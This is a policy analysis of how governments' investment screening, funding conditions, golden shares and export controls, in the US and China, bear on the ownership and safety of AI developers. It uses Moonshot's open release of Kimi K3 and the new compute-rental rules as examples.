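### Four ways to control a company through its funding

A government can withhold money from a company, attach conditions to the money, keep the company in the country, or acquire voting rights in it. These measures differ in how much they affect who owns the company, what it builds, and how safely it builds it.

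Investment restrictions change who owns shares in a startup, but they change its products only if other investors don't replace the money. Moonshot's summer funding round closed early because it had passed three times its target, according to 聯合新聞網's *月之暗面完成股份制改造 為上市鋪路*. American startups funded after the 2018 law were less inventive, which suggests that restrictions may change what startups build where replacement investors are scarcer. Restrictions could help or harm safety, since a developer short of money might train a smaller and less dangerous model, or it might cut its testing budget first.

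Conditions on an investment come closer to affecting how a developer works. CFIUS lists the terms it often uses, including board-level oversight, access controls, incident reporting, outside monitors and limits on the investor's rights. Some of these would make an AI developer safer in one respect, because good access controls make a model's weights harder to steal.

American law lets CFIUS impose conditions only against risks that the deal creates. Officials can stop a foreign fund's director from seeing a model's weights, but they can't use the fund's investment to demand tests of whether the model helps people make biological weapons, because that danger would be the same with an American investor.

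Keeping a company at home determines which government's rules it has to follow. While Manus was based in Singapore and didn't serve China, it had little reason to design products around Chinese content rules. It has a reason now that it is developing products for the Chinese market. Whether this makes AI safer depends on the home country's safety rules. If the country has none, its government gains only the ability to apply them later.

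A government shareholder could use its votes to influence product decisions directly, but so far this hasn't happened in AI. China's national AI fund owns 0.3% of DeepSeek, too little to outvote the founder, and the US government's golden share in US Steel is about plants and jobs. Dechert expects CFIUS may try new structural and governance conditions in other prominent cases. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government veto the release of a model's weights or the closure of a safety team. Officials could also use it to press for faster military work, and they may want speed more than the investors do.

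### The case for using screening to make AI safer

The argument for going further starts with commercial pressure. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper proposing that developers of the most advanced AI should need government approval, argues that competition rewards companies for releasing products before testing them properly. Its example is OpenAI, which reportedly pressed its safety team to rush tests to meet a launch date. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, complains that the three leading developers have each retreated from or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years, with no outside standard to prevent it.

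A large funding round is one of the few times when a developer urgently needs other people's agreement. A government that can delay the investment could approve it only if the developer protects its model weights, reports serious incidents and admits outside monitors. It could also turn away investors who are likely to push for speed. The Broadcom case is a loose precedent, since American officials objected to a buyout partly because they expected it to cut long-term research for profit.

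Nearly all of DeepSeek's outside investors lack votes, so they have little power to rush its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Keeping impatient investors away from a developer lets its founder be careful, but the founder may still choose to rush.

Few published proposals would use screening this way. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed the powers the American government could already use to track and license AI hardware and the creation and release of advanced models. They put CFIUS among the less promising options. They thought officials were unlikely to use it directly for such oversight, though it "could facilitate" oversight of hardware and model creation. They didn't list it as relevant to model release.

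Export controls and the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry, ranked much higher. President Biden had already issued an order under the Act that made developers report their safety test results, whether or not a foreigner was buying shares in them. President Trump later revoked the order.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, published a proposal for a law that would cover large AI developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses. Investment screening also focuses on the company, but mainly on its shareholders. The proposed law would apply to a developer's conduct even if the developer had no foreign money.

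### What goes wrong when safety depends on a funding review

Governments screen investments when someone buys shares, and in most countries only when the buyer is foreign. Britain also reviews British buyers, but normally only when they acquire a large stake. DeepSeek trained the models that made it famous without outside investors, so officials could not have used a review of its funding to examine how it tested them. Officials could therefore spend months reviewing a Gulf investment in a cautious developer without ever looking at a reckless developer funded by its founder.

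Investment restrictions could miss foreign stakes in the largest developers. Even hundreds of millions of dollars buys well under 1% of Anthropic, and a stake that small may not come with the rights that allow a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS).

Timing is another problem because leading developers release new models every few months. According to Meridian International Center, reviews are moving from assessing what a technology can do now to anticipating how it will be used later. But officials can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, and CFIUS normally can't reopen a deal it has cleared. A lasting agreement with outside monitors could cover later models, but the America First policy discourages open-ended agreements.

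The confidentiality of CFIUS reviews makes them easier to use for political ends. The law firm O'Melveny concludes from the US Steel case that politics, public opinion and other matters not directly related to security can affect a review. If safety became a reason to refuse investors, a government could use it against the backers of a company it disliked, and outsiders would have trouble checking whether the safety concern was real. Confidentiality would also mean that if CFIUS found a weakness in how one developer guards its model weights, other developers with the same weakness wouldn't hear about it.

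Delay and cost favour large companies. According to Wilson Sonsini, CFIUS leads investors to abandon, delay or shrink deals. For example, investors now commonly keep minority stakes below 10% because of a threshold in the rules. Safety conditions would add fixed costs. If an outside monitor cost $500,000 a year, the first year would use up a tenth of a $5 million funding round, but a negligible share of the $65 billion Anthropic raised.

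### Kimi K3, free to download but not to own

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 shows that limiting who can invest in a company may do little to contain its technology. In April 2026 Chinese regulators reportedly told Moonshot to refuse American investment without their approval. On July 27 the company published K3's weights, so anyone in the United States could download its best model. According to 北京日报's *月之暗面正式开源Kimi K3，人人都可下载部署* (2026), the company announced that people could use the model for their own research or build it into products.

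Along with the weights for Kimi K3, Moonshot published a 47-page report on how it trained the model and what obstacles it met, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the company also released some of the software it uses to run the model efficiently across many chips and to operate AI agents at scale.

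K3 scored close to leading American models on popular tests at the time, though a British test found its hacking abilities far behind theirs.

Hardware and licensing requirements limit who can use Moonshot's K3. The weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, and running them requires a server with many powerful chips, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Under the licence, a company that sells access to AI models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

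Moonshot was short of computing capacity, which gave it a business reason to release K3's weights openly. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that open weights let other organisations run the model on their own machines. K3 could therefore run on many more computers than Moonshot could afford or obtain.

An American who downloaded K3 got most of what a small shareholder could have learned about it:

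| | Someone who downloads K3 | An American fund with 3% of Moonshot and no special rights |
|---|---|---|
| K3's weights, report and published code | Yes | Yes, by downloading them |
| Training data, unreleased models and plans | No | No, unless Moonshot shares them |
| Part of the profits | No | Yes |
| Chinese approval | Not needed | Needed, according to the reported guidance |

Officials may have been thinking about later models or about who might eventually control the company, since the guidance makes little sense as a way to keep K3's technology from Americans. An investor with a board seat would hear about Moonshot's unpublished research, and a large American shareholder might favour a sale to an American buyer. The guidance could also help protect Moonshot's training data and the parts of its training process that it still keeps private.

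For safety, Moonshot's release of its model weights matters more than who owns the company. Once the weights are public, neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can recall them, and users can train the model further to remove its safeguards. Different investors would have mattered only if they had persuaded Moonshot not to publish the weights.

### China's October draft export list

China's draft export list of October 2026 would control AI technology itself, along with solar and medical technologies. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), counts six AI technologies that companies couldn't export at all and 17 that would need a licence. The six include models trained on the state's most sensitive data and AI that writes and alters malicious code. Public comments closed on November 15, according to The National's *China targets AI technology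 exports with new controls* (2026).

For a large model in the licensed group, much depends on how the developer shares it. The Ministry of Commerce explained its approach in answers to reporters, published in full by IT之家:

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an app or over the internet | No licence |
| Publishes the weights | Simplified procedures, such as an automatic licence |
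| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | A licence, which may be automatic |
| Gives the weights to a foreign company to run | A licence |
| Sells the company to a foreign buyer | A licence, in ChinaTalk's reading |

Under these rules, Moonshot could probably publish a successor to K3, but officials would know beforehand. The temporary registration requirement has worked that way so far. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and went ahead with open releases and foreign licences within a week, according to a state media account cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

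The rules will matter more as models grow. The draft's size threshold is two trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk counts only four Chinese models since mid-2024 that meet it. But Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times. Developers could publish large models before the rules become final, or design new ones to stay just under the threshold.

The draft export list is closer to a safety measure than any of the investment rules are, because it names dangerous abilities such as writing malicious code. The ministry says it wants to keep AI under human control. But the list covers only what leaves the country, so it would stop a Chinese company from sending a malicious-code generator abroad but wouldn't stop the company from building one or require it to test the model.

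American export controls have a similar gap. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models restricted foreigners' access to them but didn't specify how Anthropic should make them safer. Still, export controls can cover a dangerous technology regardless of who owns the company, which investment screening can't do.

### Hiring, computing, loans and customers

Companies can obtain know-how, and developers can obtain money and equipment, without anyone buying a share.

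A company can hire the people it wants from a startup without buying it. In 2024 Microsoft hired two founders of the AI startup Inflection and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Both companies were American, but a foreign company could try the same approach.

China's new rules on overseas investment also cover training programmes and cross-border staffing that could transfer restricted technology, according to China Money Network. Such rules are hard to enforce against an engineer who resigns and finds a job abroad.

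Published research is open to everyone, and the answers a model gives its customers are open to some extent. American officials have accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5, a technique called distillation. Moonshot hadn't publicly responded when it released K3's weights. If the accusation is true, know-how passed from an American developer to a Chinese one without any investment between them.

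Until recently, Chinese companies could also rent advanced American chips in other countries. The Commerce Department had advised that its export rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the customer received no hardware or software, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In mid-November 2026 the department introduced a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that rents more than a set amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China.

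The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of processing performance. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, is rated at about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, these would take about two years to do the 2 × 10^25 operations used to train the largest Chinese models. The limit therefore leaves enough computing power for ordinary business use but not for training a competitive model quickly. Linked data centres count together, which makes it harder to split up a large job.

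A new rule requires data centres to find out who owns their customers, much as officials do when they screen an investor. It also rescinded the January 2025 licence requirement for the weights of advanced models. Ending that requirement should remove one reason for foreign investors in leading American developers to file with CFIUS.

Investment restrictions partly cover loans, such as the one that shifted control of Kateeva's board. The American outbound rule applies to loans that can convert into shares. CFIUS may also review a SAFE, a common startup contract under which an investor pays now and receives shares later, according to The National Law Review. An ordinary loan repaid in cash usually falls outside screening, even though the lender can demand promises about how the company spends the money.

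Commercial partnerships are the largest gap in investment restrictions. Two Emirati customers paid Cerebras more in 2025 than G42 had once planned to invest in it. Under K3's licence, a large American cloud company that wants to sell access to the model must make an agreement with Moonshot, its Chinese developer, and any fees would help pay for the next model. American outbound investment rules may prevent a venture fund from buying shares in Moonshot, but they don't cover ordinary licence fees.

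### How American and Chinese restrictions affect each other

The US government limits American investment in Chinese AI developers to deprive them of money and expertise, while the Chinese government limits it to keep Americans from owning sensitive technology. Each government's limits also help the other. When Chinese officials tell Moonshot to refuse American money, they serve the purpose of the American outbound rule, and when the US Treasury forbids an American fund to buy into a Chinese developer, Chinese officials don't have to block that investment themselves.

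Where the restrictions overlap, as they do for the largest models, American investors could return only if both governments relaxed their rules.

Some evidence suggests that each side also reacts to the other. The Straits Times reports that China added algorithms to its export list in 2020, after Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless its American business was sold. The computing threshold in China's new draft, 10^26 operations, is the same as in Biden's 2023 order on AI, and the ministry says it referred to international practice. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, sees the draft as a response to Western restrictions, according to China Money Network (2026). The ministry says the draft isn't aimed at any country.

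The National quotes Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist, as expecting the United States to answer the draft with its own restrictions. The Treasury proposed its much wider outbound ban six days after the Chinese announcement, but the timing was probably a coincidence, because Congress had ordered new rules the previous December and officials could hardly have written them in a week.

Founders with ties to both the US and China have the most to lose, because both governments have proposed rules that would make Manus's route through Singapore harder to follow. The US Treasury's proposal could cut off American funding for a company that takes this route. According to ChinaTalk, the company would also still be subject to China's proposed export controls after moving abroad, so it would need a Chinese licence to sell itself to a foreign buyer.
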